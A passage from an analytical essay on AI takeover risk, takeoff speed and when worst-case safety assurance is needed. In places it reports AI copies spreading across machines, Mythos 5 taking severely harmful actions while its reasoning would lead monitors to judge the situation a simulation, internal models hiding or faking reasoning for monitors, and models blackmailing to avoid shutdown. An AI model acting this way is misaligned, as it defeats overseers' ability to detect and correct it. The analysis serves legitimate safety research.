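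Whether such copies multiply depends on how many attempts each one makes before someone stops it. A copy that makes n attempts, each with probability p of success, leaves pn new copies on average, so the population grows if pn is greater than 1. At a success rate of 6%, which Air and colleagues measured at the third step of one set of chains, each copy would need to make at least 17 attempts for the population to grow, compared with two at a rate of 81%.

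Those success rates come from easy targets. Each machine had a single simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers had made sure it could run the model. An escaped AI would have to find suitable machines, which are expensive and often closely watched, and stay on them once people were looking for it. A leading commercial model would first have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself. The study is good evidence that AI can carry out the technical steps in sequence, but the researchers didn't test whether it could survive against defenders.

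### Robots that still need help

AI would depend less on people if robots could maintain its machines and power supply. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task for five episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then scored on ten new scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes.

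That is impressive for a general-purpose language model, but it isn't reliable enough for maintenance work. If a repair took ten steps of this difficulty and the robot had one try at each, it would finish the repair about 0.7% of the time. Retries would help if a failed step didn't break anything.

Real robots are also doing worse than simulated ones, although the tests differ. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report by 量子位, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled a two-armed robot in 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done in this test before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds similarly fast progress across several benchmarks, but also that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks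 remain unsolved.

In December 2026, AI still depended on people for physical work. This supports the relative-power premise for now, but with scores doubling in two months, it would be unwise to assume the dependence will last until superintelligence.

### Who noticed and what they fixed

The fastest response to the four Claude incidents came from the software repository's automated security systems, which removed the malicious package after about an hour. People took much longer. Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next day had found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It discovered the fourth, from January, only in August or later, after it found a missed set of records while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else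 as serious.

Anthropic conducted its first review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so it might have found its own incidents even later if OpenAI had disclosed nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

Bowman's case for bumpers depends on developers catching misalignment like this before release, but Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's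 arguments would have led them to classify the situation as a simulation.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted the largest of these on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

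Governments responded most visibly to the cryptography findings. On December 2 the US National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up in replacing vulnerable cryptography, and eight large technology companies backed it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcements as chaotic. On the same day, the agency and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

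Institutions therefore responded and repaired some of the faults they found. But they had help they might not have with a hostile AI. The models left a full record of their actions, and the companies holding those records chose to publish what they found.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the most worrying evidence concerns models that outsiders can't examine. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources say these models are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also say the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of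 it for human monitors. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security.

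Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. If her sources are right, containment is becoming difficult before a requirement limited to superintelligent AI would apply. The report is second-hand, and it doesn't establish how many employees share these doubts. A model that its developer struggles to contain in a test might still be unable to withstand a government determined to shut it down.

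### Breach, lasting harm and takeover

AI models from several developers have breached organizations in 2026, and at least some of the victims did not notice.

No AI acting on its own is known to have done lasting harm to a country, so the evidence for this claim is about abilities. Astra can defeat strong software defences, and AI has helped find weaknesses in cryptography that many institutions share. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, including on hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of these companies sell security products, but their warning is consistent with the test results. AISI also found that novices with access to a language model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, which is relevant to the danger from pathogens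 in Vermeer's study.

These findings make serious harm to a country plausible, but they don't measure how long the harm would last. A country could probably recover from a week with its hospitals closed more easily than from an engineered pandemic.

No AI is known to have attempted a takeover, and no published test has combined the abilities a takeover would require. The copies in Palisade's study spread only between easy targets, and the best robot controllers still fail often. On this evidence, the AI systems publicly available in December 2026 probably could not take over. However, the tests and incidents involved one model or a small group of agents, so they barely test Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies.

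## The objection from fast takeoff

Even if the relative-power premise is true and human-level AI could never overpower human institutions, a company that owns such an AI can use it to build a stronger one. If the result is a superintelligence and nobody yet has methods for worst-case assurance, people will lack that assurance for the very system they wanted it for.

Bowman worries that misaligned AI researchers would sabotage the work on their successors. But an honest human-level AI that did its research quickly and well could leave people just as unprepared.

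A proponent of a late threshold can reply that the rule itself solves the problem, because developers who reach the border of superintelligence without the required assurance have to stop until the missing research is done. This is a good reply if people can recognize the border before they reach it and every leading developer obeys the rule. The faster AI improves, the less likely that is. A government might have only a few months to decide where the border lies, a company that stopped might expect its rivals to pass it within weeks, and a mistake might be irreversible.

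### How long the window might be

A simple model shows how much depends on speed. Let Y be the number of years that would separate human-level AI from superintelligence at the ordinary pace of progress, meaning the pace before AI gave researchers much help. Let m be the average factor by which AI speeds this progress up. The window then lasts

W = Y / m.

Suppose that Y is five years and that worst-case assurance takes two years to develop, counting from the arrival of human-level AI. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

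| Average speed-up | Window | Assurance ready in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | Yes |
| 5 | 1 year | No |
| 20 | 3 months | No |

With these inputs, the assurance is ready in time only if the speed-up is 2.5 or less. So progress can be too fast for the late threshold even if it takes well over a year. For example, at a speed-up of three, the window lasts 20 months, four months too short.

The speed-up probably won't stay constant, because better AI should be more helpful. Suppose the first year's worth of ordinary progress happens at the normal pace, and the pace then doubles for each further year's worth. The five years' worth then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or a little over 23 months in total. That is almost the two years required, but more than half of it is spent on the first year's worth of progress beyond human level. The strongest AI below superintelligence, which would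 presumably be the most useful for safety research, is available for only a few weeks.

AI might also speed up the safety work. If it does so by a factor of s, two years of work take 2/s years, and the assurance is ready in time if m/s is 2.5 or less, where m is the speedup of AI research. For example, if AI research goes 20 times faster, safety research has to go at least eight times faster. If AI speeds up both equally, the assurance is always ready in time in this example.

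But some safety work may not go faster. People may need to watch a system for a while, experts have to read the evidence and argue about it, and governments have to make decisions. Suppose this takes four of the 24 months. If AI speeds up everything else twentyfold, the other 20 months of work take one month, so the total is five months, but the window is only three. At a fivefold speed-up, the total is eight months, which fits within the one-year window. With enough help from AI, then, the late threshold could work in a moderately fast takeoff but not in an extremely fast one.

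Starting early also helps. If researchers have already done one of the two years of work when human-level AI arrives, they can finish in time even without AI's help, as long as the speed-up is no more than fivefold. This is another reason to prefer the weak form of the late threshold.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

The size of the speed-up depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) divides into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. A more capable AI does more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a more capable AI. The loop could weaken at any stage.

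The main constraint on a fast takeoff is computing power. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his population of copies, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) how much extra labour it takes to overcome this constraint. AI improves because developers train it with more computing power and find better algorithms. If in an ordinary year computing power triples and better algorithms make each unit three times as useful, AI improves ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. To achieve the 81-fold improvement in one year while computing power still only triples, researchers have to make algorithms 27 times better, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. Cotra herself estimates that algorithmic progress has to go about 2.5 to 3 times faster for overall progress to go twice as fast.

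Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, and experiments need computing power. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine, and raises her guess to about ten because faster researchers also run out of easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

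Her assumption matters a great deal. Under it, 100 times as much labour makes discovery ten times faster, because researchers can choose and design their experiments better. But if waiting for experiments takes up half of every project and nothing can shorten the wait, 100 times as much labour would less than double the pace.

For the same reason, faster coding doesn't necessarily mean equally fast research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.)

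Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that training a new system from scratch takes months. They look for ways around this and around the cost of experiments, and conclude that a runaway loop is possible despite both.

Finally, the remaining problems get harder. Let r be the number of times software becomes twice as efficient when researchers double the total effort they have ever put in. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, but the next doubling also takes more effort. If labour is the only thing that matters, each doubling takes

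2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, that factor is about 0.71. When the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones fit into the following 15 months, until software approaches whatever limit it has. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows to a crawl. The dividing line is r = 1. Eth and Davidson find that past data on AI algorithms are consistent with a loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

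### Two forecasts from 2025

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far such a loop might go once AI fully automates AI research. The four main inputs to their model are the initial speed-up, the value of r, the distance to the limits of software, and how quickly extra parallel workers become less useful. They estimate a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the gains from growth in computing power, although in their scenario AI achieves it through software alone.

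In the window model's terms, the study implies that once AI has automated the research, a speed-up above three is more likely than not, and one above ten is possible but unlikely. With a speed-up above three, two years of safety work would fit into the window only if AI helped with it or people had started early.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, use a different method. They assume that AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and works much faster. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people would take to reach it without AI's help and without more computing power, and how much AI at each stage would speed up the work. They use these estimates to simulate when each milestone would be reached.

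| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for bottlenecks in their first multiplier. They think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide which ones to run.

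Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast is that superintelligence arrives about one year after the superhuman coder. The window would be about nine months of that if it starts at the superhuman AI researcher, which is closer than the coder to human-level AI in general. But the forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and their interval for how long the last step would take humans alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Although it is good evidence that informed people take a window of months seriously, it only weakly supports the claim that the window will be that short.

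### Measurements from 2026

Better evidence about the early part of the loop was available by late 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long skilled people need for the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in another 22 months.

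It isn't clear what that would mean for research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any particular horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, let alone of research. The tasks behind the trend also have answers METR can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

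In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If one kind of work lags this far behind, it can hold up the rest. The averages also depend on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the progress.

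METR's study of Anthropic is the most important measurement because it concerns the speed-up itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff examined internal data for over 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 people. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than others.

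METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only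 when Anthropic's internal models are included.

None of these figures measures power over institutions. A time horizon describes how well a model does on tasks that nobody is trying to stop it from completing. OpenAI's percentages describe useful work for an employer, and METR's 1.9 is the growth rate of a test score. A takeover would also depend on how many copies of the model were running, what they could access, whether they cooperated and how well people defended themselves. AI's power could grow without any change in these figures if a government put an existing model in charge of more of its systems. And a model could do far more research than its predecessor while staying inside a data centre that people can switch off.

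The measurements are evidence about the speed-up in the window model, but not about the distance to superintelligence. If the speed-up stayed at about two, the five years of progress in the example would take two and a half years, which is just enough time for two years of safety work.

### The forecast of November 2026

Few people who study takeoff expect the speed-up to stay at two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the AI Futures Project's response to METR, written five days after METR's report. It estimates that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

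They mainly forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They now define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
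| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, which assumes an explosion driven by software | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Everyone who wrote the update expects the milestone to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They put the probability that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Experts might still be able to check such an AI's work, so it wouldn't necessarily be superintelligent.

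The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic and the last one depends directly on METR's estimate. An error in the data would therefore affect many of the dates at once. The full model had also just failed a test, since three months earlier even its most aggressive version had given a speed-up this large by November a probability of less than 4%. The project's forecasts have changed before. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

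In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who introduced the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes alignment, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If he is right, most people may not agree that the window has begun until it is almost over.

### The case for a slow takeoff

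Those who argue for a slow takeoff accept that AI is speeding up research but deny that this will continue all the way to superintelligence. The recent gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because developers can train a model on millions of such problems. It is harder to train a model to choose a promising research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and better coding will not remove this delay. METR's results on judgement support this argument, as does Epoch AI's finding that models struggled to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

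A new method can also speed up progress in a way that looks like the start of a feedback loop. Epoch AI finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributes it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for these models is two to three times as steep as for earlier ones. If most of the acceleration came from this one method, it won't necessarily compound.

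Hardware could also slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a version of this argument in which AI has to automate part of the economy, including chip factories, before it can get much smarter. Because factories take years to build and regulations add delays, each round of improvement is slow and takeoff lasts decades. In that case, there would be enough time for a late threshold to work.

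The AI 2027 team replies that smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they have. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithmic progress went ten times faster and computing power stayed the same, overall progress would still go about five times faster, which leaves one year in the window model. This depends on researchers continuing to find better algorithms without more computing power for experiments. Davidson notes that they may also need larger training runs, because some algorithms might work only at larger scales.

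METR's study has weakened the case for a slow takeoff but hasn't refuted it. Davidson argues that extra AI labour could not have roughly doubled the pace if computing power were a very tight bottleneck, because the growth of computing power hasn't accelerated. He thinks a later bottleneck was always more plausible, and that is still possible. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project.

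But Davidson also expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway feedback loop, and he doesn't think people could cope with that pace. With the inputs used above, the window would last 20 to 30 months, compared with 24 months of safety work. To be comfortable with a late threshold, one has to expect much slower progress than in a failed intelligence explosion, or expect the preparation to go well.

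### Duties tied to AI-accelerated research

Proponents of a late threshold can accept part of the objection and tie some stricter duties to the speed of AI research. Those duties would start before superintelligence, when the window begins to shrink. Lehane's condition on self-improvement is one example, and Anthropic has the most detailed version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.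 Doubling here means two years of ordinary progress in one year, which is a much stronger condition than each researcher doing twice as much work.

Having both a condition for replacing researchers and one for speed is sensible. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.8 and no more, the speed condition would never apply, yet five years of ordinary progress would take less than three years.

People disagreed about when Anthropic met the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of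 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on its overall pace and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

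This history shows how hard such a rule would be to apply. The threshold is a factor of two, which falls well within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR published its doubts about the July models 16 weeks after the date they concerned, which is longer than the whole window would last at a speed-up of 20. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

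Under its policy, Anthropic will take several steps once it meets the threshold. It will complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It will systematically assess Claude's alignment, including by looking inside the model and testing whether Anthropic's auditing methods work. It will also improve its internal testing of safeguards and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

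These duties would mostly strengthen typical-case assurance, because they would help people find and fix failures. The logs and outside reviews would also help if an AI was hiding something. But the duties don't amount to worst-case assurance, because Anthropic could carry them all out and still not know whether its next model would take a real chance to seize power. They also don't require the company to stop if the answer is unclear. The first version of the policy was stricter about stopping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

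The policy comes closer to worst-case assurance in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument should meet very high standards of evidence and allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated much of it. Showing that a catastrophe is unlikely is weaker than guaranteeing safety in any situation the AI could meet, but the argument would still have to deal with an AI that waits for an opportunity to cause harm.

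Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research. It has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy contains soft commitments and aspirations but no hard commitments, and that Anthropic itself judges whether its arguments are good enough.

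The policy has a separate threshold for AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage important work. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its AI won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting its successors' training. While the risk is only plausible, the developer can rely mostly on evidence that the AI isn't capable enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer also needs restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the AI's inclinations. This is a good model for what a policy with a late threshold should require for AI below superintelligence, because developers need more evidence as the danger grows. But it requires something close to worst-case assurance against one kind of harm while AI is still near human level.

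A different concession would be to limit the speed itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the window model, cutting the speed-up from 5 to 2.5 lengthens the window from one year to two, which is just long enough for the safety work. To choose a limit, however, a regulator would need some idea of how far away superintelligence is and how long the safety work will take. It would also need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

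## Whether human-level AI can help make superintelligence safe

In the window model, people can be ready for superintelligence even if AI makes AI research 20 times faster, as long as it makes safety research at least eight times faster. OpenAI was counting on this kind of help in 2023, before any model could provide much of it.

### The plan to automate alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", its name for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team gave itself until mid-2027. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The team would train an AI roughly as good as a person at alignment research, make sure it was aligned, and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.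 The AI would do this in steps, starting by aligning a better version of itself, which would then align the next one.

Leike expected AI to take over one kind of task at a time, rather than replace one researcher after another, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the work. If AI does a share a of the work and people spend no time on that share, each researcher can get 1/(1 − a) times as much done, which is 100 times as much at 99%. But somebody has to check what the AI does. If checking a task takes a fraction c of the time it would take to do it, the multiplier is only

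1 / (1 − a + ac).

With a at 99% and c at 10%, the result is about nine, just above the eight that the window model requires. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, the result falls to about two. So the plan works only if people can check alignment research quickly, or trust the AI enough to skip most of the checking.

Filan asked whether the plan was circular. He said an AI that can solve misalignment has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand misalignment very well, which already sounds dangerous, and he asked what would be left for it to solve if people could align it. Leike replied that nobody knows in what order AI will acquire these skills. He said developers can measure how good a model is at telling coherent lies, or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helps. He also thought the AI could do most of its work as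 small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment for a paper, so it wouldn't need long-term goals of its own. It could also be less efficient than a commercial product, because its only competitors would be human researchers.

He told Filan that for superintelligence he would want more confidence than a set of empirical tests can give, perhaps from formal verification or from a learning method with theoretical guarantees, though he didn't know whether either was possible. This is close to the late threshold, which requires good tests and close supervision for the human-level researcher and something like worst-case assurance for the superintelligence it helps to build.

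### Alignment "on easy mode"

The superalignment team no longer exists, and Leike now works at Anthropic. He returned to the plan in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*, when he was more optimistic about alignment than he had been before. He wrote that the job is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Since alignment research is his own field, he expects he and his colleagues will be able to read and understand what such a model is doing.

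Leike had been nervous in early 2025. Developers were training models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, and several of the results looked bad. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of the time were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says "didn't age well".

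His main evidence is automated auditing. One AI tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a given scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period. Simple changes to the training often worked. For example, with some extra training data, blackmail-type behaviour fell to essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

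A model might score better on an audit by recognizing that it is being audited. Leike's team found and removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. He concludes that awareness of tests explains only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic. The check is sensible, but he also calls the audits "very imperfect", and what they missed in Mythos 5 supports that judgment.

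Leike doesn't claim that his scores would carry over to superintelligence. He writes that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving alignment will be like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His evidence therefore provides typical-case assurance for AI up to about human level.

The essay also gives some evidence of how much AI was speeding up alignment research at the time. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to lose 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants. A manager who would give up a quarter of the team presumably thinks the tools make the rest at least a third more productive (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). At 10%, the gain is at least 11%. These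 figures are far below a factor of eight, though managers might have given up more staff if they had to, and the poll is a year old.

### The "sweet spot"

Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps people build still better AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make the next AI safe, measure its risks, or slow down when they need to. The second loop has to keep ahead of the first or hold it back. If AI does most of the work on AI capabilities while safety research is left to humans, who are slower and scarce, he expects people will soon have systems they can't control.

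The best time to use AI for safety is the sweet spot, when it is capable enough to help a great deal but can't disempower humanity. People can extend the sweet spot to stronger models through better computer security, closer monitoring and defences against engineered diseases, which leave AI fewer ways to disempower humanity. AI could help build these defences.

The sweet spot resembles the window but may be shorter, because it ends when AI becomes able to take over, which might happen before superintelligence. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", where people have to rely on the AI's motives. He thinks AI can still help with safety work then, but only if people have already made enough progress on those motives. He also doubts that people can keep a superintelligence safe just by limiting its options, so he expects them to leave the sweet spot eventually if they build one.

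There may also be no sweet spot, because AI may become able to take over before it becomes able to help, or at the same time. Or there may be one that people pass through too quickly. If it covers a year of progress at the ordinary rate, and AI speeds up progress twentyfold, it lasts about 18 days.

If people can manage only one short pause in AI development, Carlsmith sees a case for taking it when each month would produce a lot of AI safety research. But he isn't sure that the total time people can pause is fixed. An early pause might make a later one easier, because governments would have practised. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who pushes AI development close to disaster and promises to stop at the last second.

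Carlsmith considers three objections fundamental. People may be unable to tell whether the AI's safety research is any good, the AI may sabotage that research, and any AI capable of helping may already be capable of taking over.

### Whether people can judge the research

In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Some is ordinary science and mathematics, where people can repeat an experiment or check a proof. The rest is conceptual research, where people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them, as in philosophy. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual research.

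Research on AI capabilities consists largely of experiments and numbers. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research too, and he would use it to find better ways of checking the non-experimental part. AI can help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone, but he doesn't know how far this can go. For example, helping average online gig workers evaluate new string theory research seems hard to him.

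This matters more for worst-case assurance than for typical-case assurance. An experiment can show how often a model lies in a given set of situations, but it is at least partly a conceptual question whether an argument covers every way a superintelligence might go wrong.

Leike's answer is to turn as much alignment research as possible into numbers. One of them is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers. Researchers let a weak model supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence, and calculate

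(result − weak score) / (best score − weak score),

where the best score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, the strong one could reach 90, and it reaches 80 under weak supervision, the method recovers two thirds of the gap. AI agents are already good at this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite an experiment in which agents beat human experts at using weaker models to train stronger ones. But researchers can calculate the score only because they know the correct answers, which they won't have for work that nobody but a superintelligence can do.

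AI does much worse at research when it has no numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

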